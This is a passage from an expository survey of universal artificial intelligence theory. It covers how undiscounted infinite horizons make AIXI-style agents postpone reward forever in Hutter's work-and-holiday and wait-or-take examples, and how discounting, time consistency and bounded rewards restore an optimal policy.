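Hutter restated the construction under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy" in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, which he dated 2003 and published in 2007. Each cycle is one day, and an agent that works for n days in a row can then take n² days of holiday, so ten days of work earn a hundred days off. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each day of earned holiday and 0 for each day of work or unearned rest. The 2000 paper describes the same environment in symbols, without the heading or the holiday example.

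Long stretches of work pay better than short ones. After n days in a row, one more day adds 2n+1 days of holiday. The tenth day adds 19 and the hundredth adds 199. An agent with a known lifespan should therefore do all its work at the start, in one stretch, and stop when it has just enough days left to use the holiday. If it works for s days and rests for s², the plan fills its life exactly when s + s² = m. Solving for s gives

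$$s=\sqrt{m+\tfrac14}-\tfrac12,\qquad \text{total reward}=s^2=m+\tfrac12-\sqrt{m+\tfrac14}$$

The 2000 paper misprints the total, giving the formula for s instead of s². The later version corrects it.

No other plan does as well. If the agent works fewer than s days, it earns fewer than s² days of holiday, even if it works them all in a row. If it works more than s days, it has fewer than s² days left to rest. If it works exactly s days but splits them up, it earns less holiday. For example, ten days of work in a row earn 100 days of holiday, but two separate stretches of five earn only 50 in total.

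| Lifespan m | Days of work s | Total reward s² | Average reward per day | Share of life spent working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 0.667 | 33% |
| 110 | 10 | 100 | 0.909 | 9% |
| 10,100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.990 | 1% |
| 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.999 | 0.1% |

By comparison, Hutter notes that an agent that alternates two days of work with four days off earns only two thirds of m.

Most lifespans don't have exactly the form s + s², but this changes little. An agent with 100 days works for ten and rests for 90. With 111 days it has one day to spare, and could spend it resting without reward before it starts work. Hutter suggests breaking ties by choosing the action that comes first in order. He numbers work 0 and rest 1, so here the agent chooses work.

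### From almost no work to nothing but work

On any given day, the agent works if its lifespan m is long enough. On day 50, it works whenever m is at least 2,550, which is 50 + 50². On day 1,000, it works whenever m is at least 1,001,000. Every other day has its own threshold, so the agent's choice for each day settles on work as m grows. The limit therefore exists, and the infinite-horizon agent works every day. Its total reward is 0, which Hutter calls "obviously the worst possible behavior".

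"Lazy" is an odd word for an agent that never stops working. It better suits the agent in the wait-or-take example, which does nothing at all, and Hutter used the same phrase for that example in 2006. He also uses it in the course slides *Universal Artificial Intelligence* as shorthand for the problem of choosing a horizon.

The share of work in the table's finite plans falls from a third to a thousandth, yet their limit is to work every day. As in wait-or-take, the limit is not one of the finite plans, because there is no lifespan for which working every day is the right plan.

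The longer this agent works, the more it gains by postponing its holiday another day, whereas in wait-or-take the gain from one more cycle of waiting shrinks towards zero. After 1,000 days of work, the agent could start a holiday of a million days, but one more day of work would add 2,001 days to it.

Giving the agent a very large finite lifespan doesn't help much. Hutter was unsure whether the choice of lifespan, m, mattered much, as long as it was large and easy to describe, and gave 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ as an example. An agent with that lifespan would work for 2³²⁷⁶⁸ days before its first holiday. That number has 9,865 digits, whereas the age of the universe in days has 13. The plan is optimal for the stated lifespan, but an agent switched off before its first holiday would have earned nothing.

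### A good policy that the limit misses

Hutter doesn't work out what an agent with an endless life should do in this environment. A short calculation, which is not in his papers, shows that it can do very well. Let the agent work for one day and rest for one, then work for two and rest for four, then work for three and rest for nine, and so on. After N such blocks it has worked for N(N+1)/2 days and rested for N(N+1)(2N+1)/6, all of them paid. Its average reward is therefore

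$$\frac{2N+1}{2N+4}$$

After ten blocks, the agent has had 385 paid days out of 440, an average of 0.875. After a hundred blocks, it has had 338,350 out of 343,400, or about 0.985. The average dips during each new stretch of work, but the dips become negligible. Eleven days of work after the tenth block lower the average from 0.875 to 0.854, while 101 days of work after the hundredth block lower it by only 0.0003. The average therefore tends to 1. Since no day earns more than 1, no policy can do better by this measure.

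So this environment has an optimal policy under the limit average. The agent only needs to take each holiday before it starts to earn a longer one. The fault lies in how Hutter's construction goes from finite plans to an infinite one. In wait-or-take, by contrast, one could blame the problem itself, because no policy achieves the best possible sum.

The undiscounted sum doesn't distinguish this policy from much worse ones, because their totals are also infinite. Alternating two days of work with four of rest averages a reward of 2/3 per day, while taking one day off after every 999 days of work averages 0.001. Endless work still ranks last by both the sum and the limit average, because it scores 0 on each, so an agent that compared complete policies by either measure would reject it.

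Comparing actions one day at a time does not rule out endless work, even with the limit average. Work and rest tie every day because an average of 1 is still achievable after either. In the terms of the previous section, endless work is conserving but not equalizing.

### Would AIXI learn to fail?

Unlike AIμ, AIXI doesn't know the rule about holidays and has to discover it. Hutter expected it to do so after trying both actions for a while. The simplest programs that fit the data would then dominate its mixture, and it would behave as AIμ does. That is what its designer would want if its lifespan were finite, but Hutter concluded in the 2000 paper that AIXI with an infinite lifespan fails just as AIμ does. In the later version, he wrote that it "(probably)" fails.

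Hutter took some comfort in the fact that AIμ fails too, so the weakness is not specific to AIXI. In 2000 he added that no system can be better than AIμ. That is true for any finite lifespan but not for the infinite-horizon agent, because a policy of ever longer blocks earns an average reward of 1 in an environment where AIμ averages 0. The remark does not appear in the later version.

There is good reason to think that AIXI could learn the rule, because a day wasted on an experiment in the work-and-holiday environment does no lasting harm and the agent can always try again. Hutter contrasts such cases with an example he calls heaven and hell, in which the first action determines whether every later reward is 1 or 0. An agent that doesn't know which action leads to heaven may lose every later reward before it has learned anything.

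But the agent can learn how long holidays last only by taking them, because it receives 0 every day it works, whatever the holiday rule is. Hutter's argument therefore requires the agent to experiment with rest early on and then extrapolate from short holidays to enormous ones. Suppose it has seen two days of work earn four days off and three days earn nine. Programs that follow the same rule but cap holidays at 10,000 days fit those observations equally well, so they keep some weight in the mixture. An agent with an unbounded lifespan has to take these programs into account, because they differ from the true rule on exactly the long holidays it is working for.

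Hutter himself raised a more general version of this difficulty in a shorter account published in December 2000, *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*. He noted that theorists had proved the mixture ξ to be a good approximation of the true environment only when the history is much longer than the horizon. An agent that has lived for 1,000 cycles can rely on the approximation for the next ten, for example, but not for the next million. With an infinite lifespan, the history is never long enough. The proof also covers only the events that actually occur, while the agent has to compare them with what would follow from other actions. In 2009, Hutter reported in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* that the predictions also converge when the agent looks several steps ahead, but this result does not cover predictions about actions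 the agent never takes.

Later results made it harder to assume that AIXI learns whatever it needs to know. Leike and Hutter showed that it can misbehave drastically with an unlucky choice of universal Turing machine, which is in effect the programming language used to measure program length. With some languages, then, AIXI might never test the rule properly. Catt's *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2022) also cites a proof that no deterministic agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, meaning roughly that none can learn to do as well as the informed agent in every computable environment. This applies to AIXI, which is deterministic once it has a way to break ties.

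AIXI may still work forever, but Hutter only sketches the argument, so it is more accurate to say that it "probably" would. Failing to learn might even help AIXI. If it wrongly concluded that no holiday lasts longer than four days, it might settle into working for two days and resting for four. Its average reward would then be 2/3, while AIμ, which has perfect knowledge, averages 0.

### The conjecture about separable environments

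Hutter suspected that the work-and-holiday environment was a special case. He described it as highly non-local in time because a day's work may pay off only after an arbitrarily long delay. He thought that in many other environments the distant future would have less and less influence on what the agent should do now.

The clearest case is an environment made up of separate episodes, such as a series of chess games in which no game affects the next. Hutter calls such environments factorizable. Once the agent's lifespan extends past the end of the current game, lengthening it doesn't change the best move. The limit therefore gives the same moves as the finite plans, and the agent collects its reward at the end of each game. Hutter argued in 2000 that ξ would acquire this property as it approached the true environment. If so, starting with an infinite lifespan would cause AIXI to make mistakes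 for only a finite number of cycles.

He then conjectured that the limit also leads to correct behaviour in a much wider class of environments, which he called weakly separable. The 2000 paper further supposes that the ordinary limit exists there, a claim that he later left out. Neither version contains a proof, and Hutter says that he uses "weakly separable" in a qualitative sense. He gives three examples of properties that count as weak separability:

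- An environment is *farsighted* if the informed agent's action settles down as the lifespan grows.
- It is *asymptotically learnable* if, in the long run, AIXI chooses a different action from AIμ in a vanishing share of cycles, when both face the history that AIXI has produced.
- It is *relevant* if it matters for artificial intelligence. Hutter uses this word to set aside strange environments that might spoil his claims, but doesn't define it further.

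These properties do little to exclude Hutter's own counterexample. In the 2000 paper, he says that the work-and-holiday environment is not farsighted. The later version correctly says that it is, because the action for each day settles on work. If AIXI does come to imitate AIμ, as Hutter expected, the environment is also asymptotically learnable even though both agents earn nothing, since the definition counts only disagreements between them. The environment even seems to be what Hutter calls forgetful, meaning that the first few cycles eventually stop affecting what happens next, because the holiday earned by a completed stretch of work lasts for only a limited time.

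Relevance is the only property without a definition. If the conjecture excludes the work-and-holiday environment only by calling it irrelevant, it amounts to little more than the claim that the limit works except where it fails. A useful version would need a condition on how long a reward can depend on earlier actions. Limiting the environment's memory would not be enough for AIμ. In the two-cycle job example, what happens next depends only on whether the agent has just begun a job, yet AIμ can idle forever if it breaks ties badly. AIXI may be safer in this case, because exact ties are less likely in a mixture of so many programs.

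In *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*, Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers handle an unbounded time horizon T differently. They introduce negative goals, or "repellors", outcomes for the agent to avoid, and draw on ruin theory, the mathematics of going bankrupt. The probability of avoiding ruin up to time T can't rise as T grows and can't fall below zero, so it always has a limit. An agent also loses nothing by putting off an outcome it never wants. But this approach changes the agent's goal, so it doesn't show when AIXI's original goal of collecting rewards is safe.

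Hutter's conjecture appears to still be open. In their summary of their 2024 textbook, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter, Quarel and Catt promise an account of twenty years of progress in the field but mention no result about undiscounted lifespans. Research has largely moved to a version of AIXI in which the question doesn't arise. *On the Computability of AIXI*, for example, discounts the rewards when it gives the agent an infinite horizon.

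## Averages, moving horizons and discounting, 2002 to 2006

Between 2002 and 2006, Hutter examined several ways to value the rewards of an agent that runs forever. The agent could maximize its average reward, plan up to a horizon that moves forward over time, or give later rewards less weight. In wait-or-take, the agent collects a reward only under the third method, which makes waiting less valuable.

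### What the limit average leaves out

As the first section showed, delaying once more never lowers the limit average, but delaying forever can lower it to 0. Hutter proved the general result that explains this in 2006, and called it both obvious and a problem. He showed that the average from cycle 1 and the average from any later fixed cycle have the same limit, if either has one.

The limit of the average reward may also not exist. If runs of ones and zeros alternate and each run is twice as long as the one before, the average keeps oscillating between 1/3 and 2/3. Derman's criterion uses the lower limit of the average for such a sequence, but a finite delay doesn't change the value it assigns either.

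An obvious repair is to break ties between policies with equal averages by comparing their early rewards. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* describes one such rule, bias optimality, which prefers the policy with the larger total over some initial segment. In wait-or-take every policy averages 0, so the rule compares totals over the first m cycles and selects the policy that takes in cycle m, but someone still has to choose m. A related score, the differential gain, adds up the amounts by which rewards exceed the long-run average. Since that average is 0 here, the differential gain equals the undiscounted sum, which has no maximum. Hutter also objected in 2003 that the differential gain may oscillate forever in general environments, so the convergence problem returns.

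Average reward is also a problem for learning agents. In 2002 Hutter proved that if some policies approach the best average reward in every environment of a class, then agents that plan over a weighted mixture of those environments do too. But the theorem covers a series of agents, one for each lifespan m, which come close to the best average only when m is large. It gives no guarantee for a single agent that lives forever, and the work-and-holiday example shows that a series of good agents can converge to a useless one. Hutter therefore turned to discounted rewards in the second half of the paper.

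### A horizon that moves with the agent

Chess programs usually search a fixed number of moves ahead, make the best move they find, and then search equally far ahead from the new position. An agent with an endless life could do the same. It would not need to know its lifespan, and each plan would cover only finitely many cycles.

Hutter showed in 2006 that a moving horizon fails in the wait-or-take problem. Suppose an agent counts only the rewards of the current cycle and the next. In cycle 10 it can take 0.9 now or 10/11, about 0.909, in cycle 11, so it plans to wait one cycle. But in cycle 11 it can take 0.909 now or about 0.917 in cycle 12, so it drops its plan and waits again. The same thing happens in every later cycle, so the agent never takes a reward and earns nothing.

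Looking further ahead doesn't help. With a horizon of 100 cycles, the agent plans in cycle 10 to take in cycle 109, and in cycle 11 to take in cycle 110. A horizon that lengthens with the agent's age doesn't help either. Hutter warned in 2002 that planning in cycle k up to cycle k² can perform very badly. In wait-or-take, such an agent plans in cycle 10 to take in cycle 100, and in cycle 11 to take in cycle 121.

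In *General Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) point out that programs for two-player games routinely use fixed horizons and rarely seem to suffer from this problem. They presume that most strategic games don't have rewards like those in wait-or-take.

### Changing plans and infinite patience

The agent with a moving horizon and the undiscounted agent both wait forever, but for different reasons. The agent with a moving horizon has a best plan in every cycle, and that plan ends with taking the reward. It would earn 0.909 if it carried out the plan it made in cycle 10, but it doesn't because its preferences change. In cycle 10 it gives no weight to a reward in cycle 12, but in cycle 11 it gives that reward full weight.

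The undiscounted agent's preferences never shift, and it has no best plan to abandon.

Lattimore and Hutter give an exact test for the first kind of failure. They let an agent use a different list of reward weights in each cycle, and call the weights time-consistent if the agent's optimal policies stay the same from cycle to cycle in every environment their theory covers. They prove that this holds exactly when, for all rewards from cycle k on, the weights used in cycle k are a constant multiple of those used in cycle 1, so that the relative weight of any two future dates never changes.

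A moving horizon fails this test because the agent weights cycles 11 and 12 one to zero in cycle 10, but one to one in cycle 11. A fixed lifespan passes, as does giving every cycle a weight of 1, so an undiscounted agent can be consistent and still never act.

Foresight also separates the two cases. Suppose the agent knows how its later selves will choose and treats them as players in a game. Lattimore and Hutter look for a policy that no single self would want to depart from, given what the others do. For the two-cycle horizon they find exactly two such policies. If the agent hasn't yet taken the reward, it takes it in odd cycles under one policy and in even cycles under the other. Each self waits if it expects its successor to take the reward, and otherwise takes it. In their version, which starts with the reward of 1/2, the agent earns either 1/2 at once or 2/3 one cycle later. By the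 same reasoning, an agent with a horizon of 100 cycles would take the reward in every hundredth cycle if it hadn't already.

An undiscounted agent gets no such help. From cycle 2 on, each self wants to take only if no later self will. If the self in cycle 50 takes, stability requires that no later self does, but then the self in cycle 51 would want to take. If no self ever takes, each of them would do better by taking. So no pattern of choices is stable. Randomizing doesn't change this, because the values of a stable pattern would have to solve the Bellman equation from the section on dynamic programming. Every solution is at least 1, but every policy earns less than 1.

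### Discounting restores a best time

The standard remedy is geometric discounting, with the fixed discount factor that the section on dynamic programming called β. Hutter calls it γ and writes the value of a reward sequence from cycle k on as

$$V_k=(1-\gamma)\sum_{i\ge k}\gamma^{\,i-k}\,r_i$$

The factor 1−γ only rescales the sum, so a reward of 1 in every cycle has a value of 1. The weights pass the consistency test because the relative weight of two dates depends only on the time between them. Robert Strotz showed in the 1950s that no other discount based only on the length of the delay passes the test.

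In wait-or-take, the comparison under Blackwell optimality showed that one more cycle of waiting pays when the discount factor is above 1−1/k². The agent therefore waits as long as

$$k^2<\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

Because k² keeps growing, the agent never has a reason to wait again once k² has passed this limit. With γ = 0.9, the limit is 10. In cycle 3 the agent waits, because waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675, slightly more than the 0.667 it could take immediately. In cycle 4 it takes 0.75, because waiting would be worth only 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

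| Discount factor γ | 1/(1−γ) | Cycle in which the agent takes | Reward | Effective horizon in cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 4 | 0.75 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10 or 11 (tie) | 0.9 or 0.909 | 69 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 100 or 101 (tie) | 0.99 or 0.9901 | 6,932 |
| 0.999999 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 or 1,001 (tie) | 0.999 or 0.999001 | 693,147 |

The last column gives the effective horizon, which is the number of cycles after which at most half of the remaining weight is left. The ties are harmless because an agent that waits in cycle 10 strictly prefers to take the reward in cycle 11.

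Discounting also stops the agent from working forever in the work-and-holiday environment. If values are scaled so that a reward of 1 every day is worth 1, the n² days of holiday earned by n days of unbroken work are worth 1−γ^(n²) by themselves. Working another day earns nothing today and at most a reward of 1 every day from tomorrow, so it is worth at most γ. Resting is therefore better once γ^(n²) is below 1−γ. The agent takes its holiday after at most 22 days of work with γ = 0.99, and after at most 304 with γ = 0.9999.

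Even a short moving horizon can be enough for a discounting agent. With γ = 0.9 and a search only two cycles deep, it still takes the reward in cycle 4, because it only needs to compare taking the reward now with taking it one cycle later. Lattimore and Hutter bound the loss from cutting off a summable, time-consistent discount after N cycles. Measured with the weights the agent uses in the first cycle, the loss is at most roughly the total weight of cycles N to 2N. For γ = 0.9 and N = 100, that is less than 0.0003, compared with a value of about 9 for a reward of 1 in every cycle.

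### Discounts that lengthen with age

Geometric discounting gives the agent the same effective horizon all its life. Hutter preferred weights that fall more slowly, such as the quadratic weights 1/(k(k+1)) for cycle k. The weights from cycle k onward sum to 1/k. An agent in cycle k therefore gives half of its remaining weight to the next k cycles, so its effective horizon always equals its age. Hutter suggested that people are roughly like this, since at age k they seldom plan for more than the next k years.

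| Discount | Weight of cycle k | Effective horizon in cycle k |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifespan m | 1 up to cycle m, then 0 | about (m−k+1)/2 |
| Geometric | γᵏ | constant |
| Quadratic | 1/(k(k+1)) | k |
| Power, with ε > 0 | 1/k¹⁺ᵋ | about (2^(1/ε)−1)k |
| Near-harmonic | 1/(k ln² k) | about k² |

With quadratic weights, taking the reward in cycle k of wait-or-take is worth (k−1)/(k²(k+1)). This is 0 for k = 1, 0.083 for k = 2 and 0.056 for k = 3, and it keeps falling after that. The agent therefore takes the reward in cycle 2 and earns 1/2, less than even the agent with γ = 0.9 earns. Every power discount in the table leads to the same choice, because the agent's horizon is very short in the early cycles.

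An older agent is more patient. If the same series of opportunities starts in cycle 1,000 instead, the agent with quadratic weights takes the 23rd opportunity and earns 0.957. If it starts in cycle 1,000,000, the agent takes the 708th and earns 0.9986.

In 2003 Hutter suggested that a horizon proportional to the agent's age would behave much like a power discount. But in wait-or-take, the agent with a power discount takes in cycle 2, while the agent with a sharp horizon of k further cycles always plans to take at the end of its window and never does.

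Raising γ with age is no substitute either. Hutter remarks that an agent can't do this consistently, and in wait-or-take the inconsistency can make it wait forever. If the agent in cycle k discounts geometrically with γ = 1−1/(2k²), it waits whenever k² is less than 2k², which is true in every cycle. In cycle 10 it plans to take in cycle 15, but in cycle 15 it plans to take in cycle 22. It earns nothing because its weights are inconsistent, even though they have a finite sum in every cycle. The undiscounted agent's weights are consistent but have an infinite sum. Quadratic weights, and geometric weights with a fixed γ, are consistent and have a finite sum.

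Many discounts satisfy both summability and consistency. In 2003 Hutter favoured the slowest one he could justify, which gives cycle k a weight of 2^(−K(k)), where K(k) is the length of the shortest program that prints k. With these weights, the agent's horizon grows faster than any computable function. By 2006 he was recommending quadratic weights, which are much easier to work with.

### When average and discounted values agree

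Hutter's main theorem of 2006 compares average and discounted reward for any sequence of rewards between 0 and 1 and any summable weights γ₁, γ₂, … that never increase. Let U_m be the average of the first m rewards, and let V_k be the discounted sum of rewards from cycle k on, divided by the remaining weight Γ_k = γ_k + γ_{k+1} + ⋯. The theorem states that if U_m has a limit as m grows and V_k has a limit as k grows, the two limits are equal.

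The key step is to write the discounted value as a mixture of averages. Since the weights never increase, one can cut them into horizontal layers, and each layer covers a stretch of cycles evenly. This gives

$$V_k=\frac{1}{\Gamma_k}\sum_{j\ge k}(\gamma_j-\gamma_{j+1})\left[\,jU_j-(k-1)U_{k-1}\right]$$

The bracketed term is the total reward from cycle k to cycle j. If all the averages involved are within ε of some number α, then V_k is within (1+2c)ε of α, where c is an upper bound on kγ_k/Γ_k. For quadratic weights this ratio is always below 1, so V_k is within 3ε of α. For geometric weights it equals (1−γ)k, which has no upper bound, so the average can converge while the discounted value does not. A similar argument shows that if the discounted value converges, so does the average, for discounts whose horizon grows no faster than the agent's age.

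Three sequences show how the horizon decides which limits exist:

| Rewards | Average | Geometric | Quadratic | Near-harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 1/2 | alternates between 1/(1+γ) and γ/(1+γ) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Runs of length 1, 2, 3, 4, … | 1/2 | swings between 0 and 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Runs of length 1, 2, 4, 8, … | swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | swings between 0 and 1 | swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | 1/2 |

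In the second row, the runs eventually become much longer than the fixed geometric horizon. At the start of a long run of zeros, the agent's discounted value is close to 0, even though half of all rewards are 1. The near-harmonic horizon covers more and more runs, even when the runs double in length.

The theorem requires weights that never increase. If the weights are zero in every odd cycle and the rewards are 1 in exactly those cycles, the discounted value is 0 and the average is 1/2. The discount based on program length sometimes increases, because a round number like a million has a shorter program than most of its neighbours, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover that discount.

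The average is still not a safe goal. In the recurring version of wait-or-take, a policy that takes in cycle 100 has a limit average of 0.99, and its discounted value from cycle 101 on is also 0.99. A policy that never takes scores 0 on both. The theorem holds for each of these policies. But as γ approaches 1, the best policy takes later and later, as in the earlier table of taking times. The averages of these policies approach 1, while the policies themselves approach the one that never takes, which averages 0. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it compares two scores for one fixed sequence of rewards, and here the policy changes with γ.

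Like the average, the discounted value in the theorem overlooks any finite delay, because it is measured in the distant future, when the delay is over. A discounting agent acts in good time because it maximizes the value from its current cycle onward. Hutter therefore warned that the limiting policies for γ → 1 and m → ∞ can perform very poorly, and that one would have to fix γ in advance, adding "but how?" in brackets.

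### The price of a time scale

One common defence of γ is that it stands for the chance of surviving each cycle. If an agent has a 1% risk of being switched off in any cycle, then γ = 0.99 gives the correct expected total. If there is no such risk, γ needs some other justification. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* describes discounting future rewards as hard to justify in many realistic AI problems.

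Every discount introduces a time scale, as Hutter had objected. For geometric discounting, it is about 1/(1−γ) cycles. An agent with γ = 0.95 plans no more than 10 to 20 cycles ahead. An effective horizon of 5 is enough for tic-tac-toe but far too short for chess, and for any fixed horizon some task needs a longer one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the effective horizon as the time that covers all but a fraction ε of the remaining discount weight, so its length also depends on ε. With γ = 0.99, 69 cycles cover half of the weight and 459 cover 99% of it.

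In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) used a simulation to measure how much reward an agent loses by having a short horizon. Their agent knew its environment and approximated AIμ by searching through possible futures. In each cycle it could take an immediate reward of 4 or continue along a path that gave 1,000 after six steps. Under geometric discounting with γ at 0.4 or below, it always took the small reward and earned 792 in 200 cycles. With γ at 0.6 or above, it followed the path and earned about 33,000. The agent never departed from its previous plan under geometric discounting, so being consistent did not prevent it from being short-sighted.

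A short horizon also discourages learning. The standard example is a row of slot machines with unknown payout rates. Trying a machine that has done badly so far lowers the expected reward now but may increase reward for the rest of the agent's life. A geometric discounter counts only a limited part of that life. Hutter cites results showing that, for every γ below 1, an agent that maximizes expected discounted reward can settle on an inferior machine forever.

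Quadratic weights avoid this. In 2002 Hutter proved that an agent planning over a mixture of environments eventually does as well as one that knows the true environment, if two conditions hold. In every environment of the mixture, some policy must keep returning to every state, and the ratio of successive weights must tend to 1. Quadratic weights satisfy the second condition, but geometric weights don't, because their ratio is always γ. But for the class of all computable environments, no deterministic agent meets the strong standard of learning mentioned in the previous section, and *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) shows that whether any agent meets a weaker one depends on the discount.

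Quadratic weights are also partly arbitrary because they depend on when the count of cycles begins, although they introduce no fixed number of cycles. In the earlier example, an agent in its first cycles settles for 1/2, but a million cycles later it holds out for 0.9986. In 2003, Hutter was uneasy about limiting an agent's foresight to some multiple of its age from the start, although he thought such a horizon might serve every practical need.

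### Rewards that outgrow the discount

Discounting restores a best time to take the reward only if the rewards don't grow as fast as the weights shrink. Rewards between 0 and 1 always meet this condition, because the value still uncollected shrinks to zero whatever the agent does. The general theorem that a best policy exists under summable discounting relies on the same fact. Without an upper limit on rewards, the original wait-or-take problem can be recreated for any weights γ_k by setting the reward for taking in cycle k to (k−1)/(kγ_k), which cancels the discount.

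With γ = 0.9, the agent immediately takes a reward that grows by 10% per cycle, because the reward's discounted value falls by 1% with each cycle of delay. If the reward grows by 20% per cycle, its discounted value rises by 8% per cycle, and the agent waits forever. If it grows by a factor of 1/γ, or about 11% per cycle, all taking times are equally good. If it grows by a fixed amount per cycle, the agent waits but eventually takes it. For example, if the reward in cycle k is k, the agent takes it in cycle 9 or 10.

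Quadratic weights suit a learning agent best, but they protect less against a growing reward than geometric weights do, because they shrink more slowly. If taking in cycle k gives a reward of k², its discounted value is k²/(k(k+1)) = k/(k+1), or 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, the same payoffs as in wait-or-take. With geometric weights and γ = 0.9, the agent would take this reward in cycle 19.

Economists face the same problem with investments. If the income from a project grows faster than the interest rate, and the investor can build only once, it may always be more profitable to build later. Their models therefore limit growth relative to the discount. *Dynamic Programming with State-Dependent Discounting* (2019) sets such a limit for problems where the discount factor and the growth rate both vary randomly. In the simplest case, the condition is βα^θ < 1, where β is a constant discount factor,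 the state grows by at most a factor of α per cycle, and the reward rises by a factor of 2^θ when the state doubles.

For example, suppose an asset grows by 5% per cycle and β is 0.97. If the agent's reward for selling is the asset's value, θ is 1 and the product is about 1.019, so selling later is always better. If the reward is the square root of the value, θ is 1/2 and the product is about 0.994, so the agent sells at once. When growth and discount vary, the condition applies to their combined effect over many cycles, so growth can outweigh discounting in a few cycles without violating it.

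## When a best policy exists: continuity, survival and computability, 2009 to 2017

Discounting gives wait-or-take a best time to act, and this result generalizes. Every environment has an optimal policy if rewards lie between 0 and 1, their weights have a finite sum, and there are finitely many possible actions and percepts. Lattimore and Hutter proved this theorem in their work on time-consistent discounting, and Leike and Hutter rely on it to ensure that AIXI exists. It applies to AIXI because the mixture ξ is one of the environments that the theorem covers.

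### Why a limit of policies keeps its value

The proof compares policies by how long they agree. If two policies choose the same actions for the first k cycles, they earn the same expected rewards in those cycles, and only later rewards can make a difference. With Γ_k again standing for the total weight from cycle k onward, their values differ by at most

$$\frac{\Gamma_{k+1}}{\Gamma_1}$$

which is the share of the total weight that falls after cycle k. For geometric discounting with γ = 0.99, this share is 0.37 after 100 cycles. For quadratic weights it is 1/(k+1), so 99 cycles of agreement are enough to bring the values within 0.01 of each other.

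Some sequence of policies has values that approach the supremum. There are finitely many actions in cycle 1, so infinitely many of these policies choose the same one. There are also finitely many possible histories at the start of cycle 2, so infinitely many of the policies that share the first action also agree on what to do after each history. If we repeat this selection for every later cycle, the shared choices form a complete policy, and for any k, infinitely many policies in the original sequence agree with it for the first k cycles. By continuity, its value is arbitrarily close to values that approach the supremum, so it must equal the supremum.

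Without discounting, one can still construct the limit policy, but nothing ties its value to the values of the policies that approach it. In wait-or-take, the policy "take in cycle k" agrees with "never take" for k−1 cycles:

| Policy | Undiscounted value | Discounted value, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Take in cycle 10 | 0.9 | 0.822 |
| Take in cycle 100 | 0.99 | 0.366 |
| Take in cycle 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.00004 |
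| Never take | 0 | 0 |

The undiscounted values rise towards 1 and then drop to 0 at the limit. The discounted values fall smoothly to 0, so policies close to the limit policy are also bad, and seeking higher value does not lead towards it.

The same bound repairs Hutter's construction from 2000, which kept the actions that keep recurring in the best plans as the lifespan grows. Under a summable discount, the best plan for lifespan m falls short of the optimal value by at most the share of the discount weight that lies after cycle m. An agent that always performs a recurring action is therefore optimal, whichever recurring action it chooses. Later work takes this for granted. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for example, defines the optimal policy up to a fixed lifespan and adds only that discounting extends it to infinite horizons.

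The theorem requires a finite set of actions. If the agent could name any whole number n in cycle 1 and receive a reward of 1−1/n, no choice would be best, whatever the discount. Lattimore and Hutter expect most of their results to hold in such cases if optimal policies are replaced with ε-optimal ones.

They accept either a summable discount or undiscounted rewards in an environment that itself makes late rewards negligible. In the undiscounted case, the largest expected reward that any policy can collect after cycle t must tend to zero as t grows. Wait-or-take fails this test. Each policy collects nothing after some cycle, but for every cycle there are policies that collect almost 1 after it. A limit on the total reward is therefore not enough. If the reward for taking in cycle k were 1/k instead, the environment would pass, and the best policy would be to take at once.

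When an environment fails the test, even ε-optimal policies may not exist. Suppose that taking the reward in cycle k yields 1 per cycle for k cycles and then nothing. The supremum of the total reward is infinite, but every policy that takes the reward in a fixed cycle earns a finite total, so it is infinitely far below the supremum.

The condition also guarantees a stable pattern of choices among the agent's successive selves, whatever discount each uses. Undiscounted wait-or-take has no such pattern, which is possible because it does not meet the condition.

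### Unbounded goals and mixtures over programs

AIXI has another problem with undiscounted sums that AIμ can avoid. AIXI's mixture includes an environment that gives a reward of 1 in every cycle, whatever the agent does. Because that environment has positive weight, every policy has an infinite expected total reward, and the agent has no basis for choosing between policies.

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) showed that a goal that gives every possible history a finite score can still fail to give policies a finite expected utility if the scores have no upper limit. An example is a goal worth k points if a certain signal first arrives in cycle k, and 0 if it never arrives. De Blanc assumed that the agent gives positive probability to every computable environment, and that a program can compute a positive lower bound on that probability from the environment's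 description. The expected utility of every policy is then either infinite or undefined.

The argument compares how large the payoffs get with how fast their probabilities shrink. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs on a fixed input, ignoring programs that never halt. B(n) exceeds any given computable function infinitely often. For each n, one can build an environment that runs the program that outputs B(n), then gives the agent percepts with utility of at least B(n). Describing this environment takes little more than specifying that program, so its probability has a lower bound that shrinks at a computable rate. Probability times utility is therefore at least 1 for infinitely many environments, so the expected utility sum can't converge.

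These environments don't respond to the agent's actions, so no policy avoids them. Experience doesn't help either, since one can build them to fit any history the agent has seen.

De Blanc lists several ways to avoid the problem. A smaller class of environments might work, as might a goal that depends on something other than percepts. Some uncomputable goals also work. If the agent values a sequence of percepts by the length of the shortest program that prints it, utility is unbounded but its expectation is finite. The simplest remedy is to bound the utility. De Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) had already considered an agent that values the outputs of an unknown function, and found that a computable utility has convergent expectations if and only if it is bounded.

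The wait-or-take example shows that a bound alone does not ensure that a best policy exists. AIXI needs boundedness and continuity, and bounded rewards with a summable discount provide both.

### Can the risk of death replace discounting?

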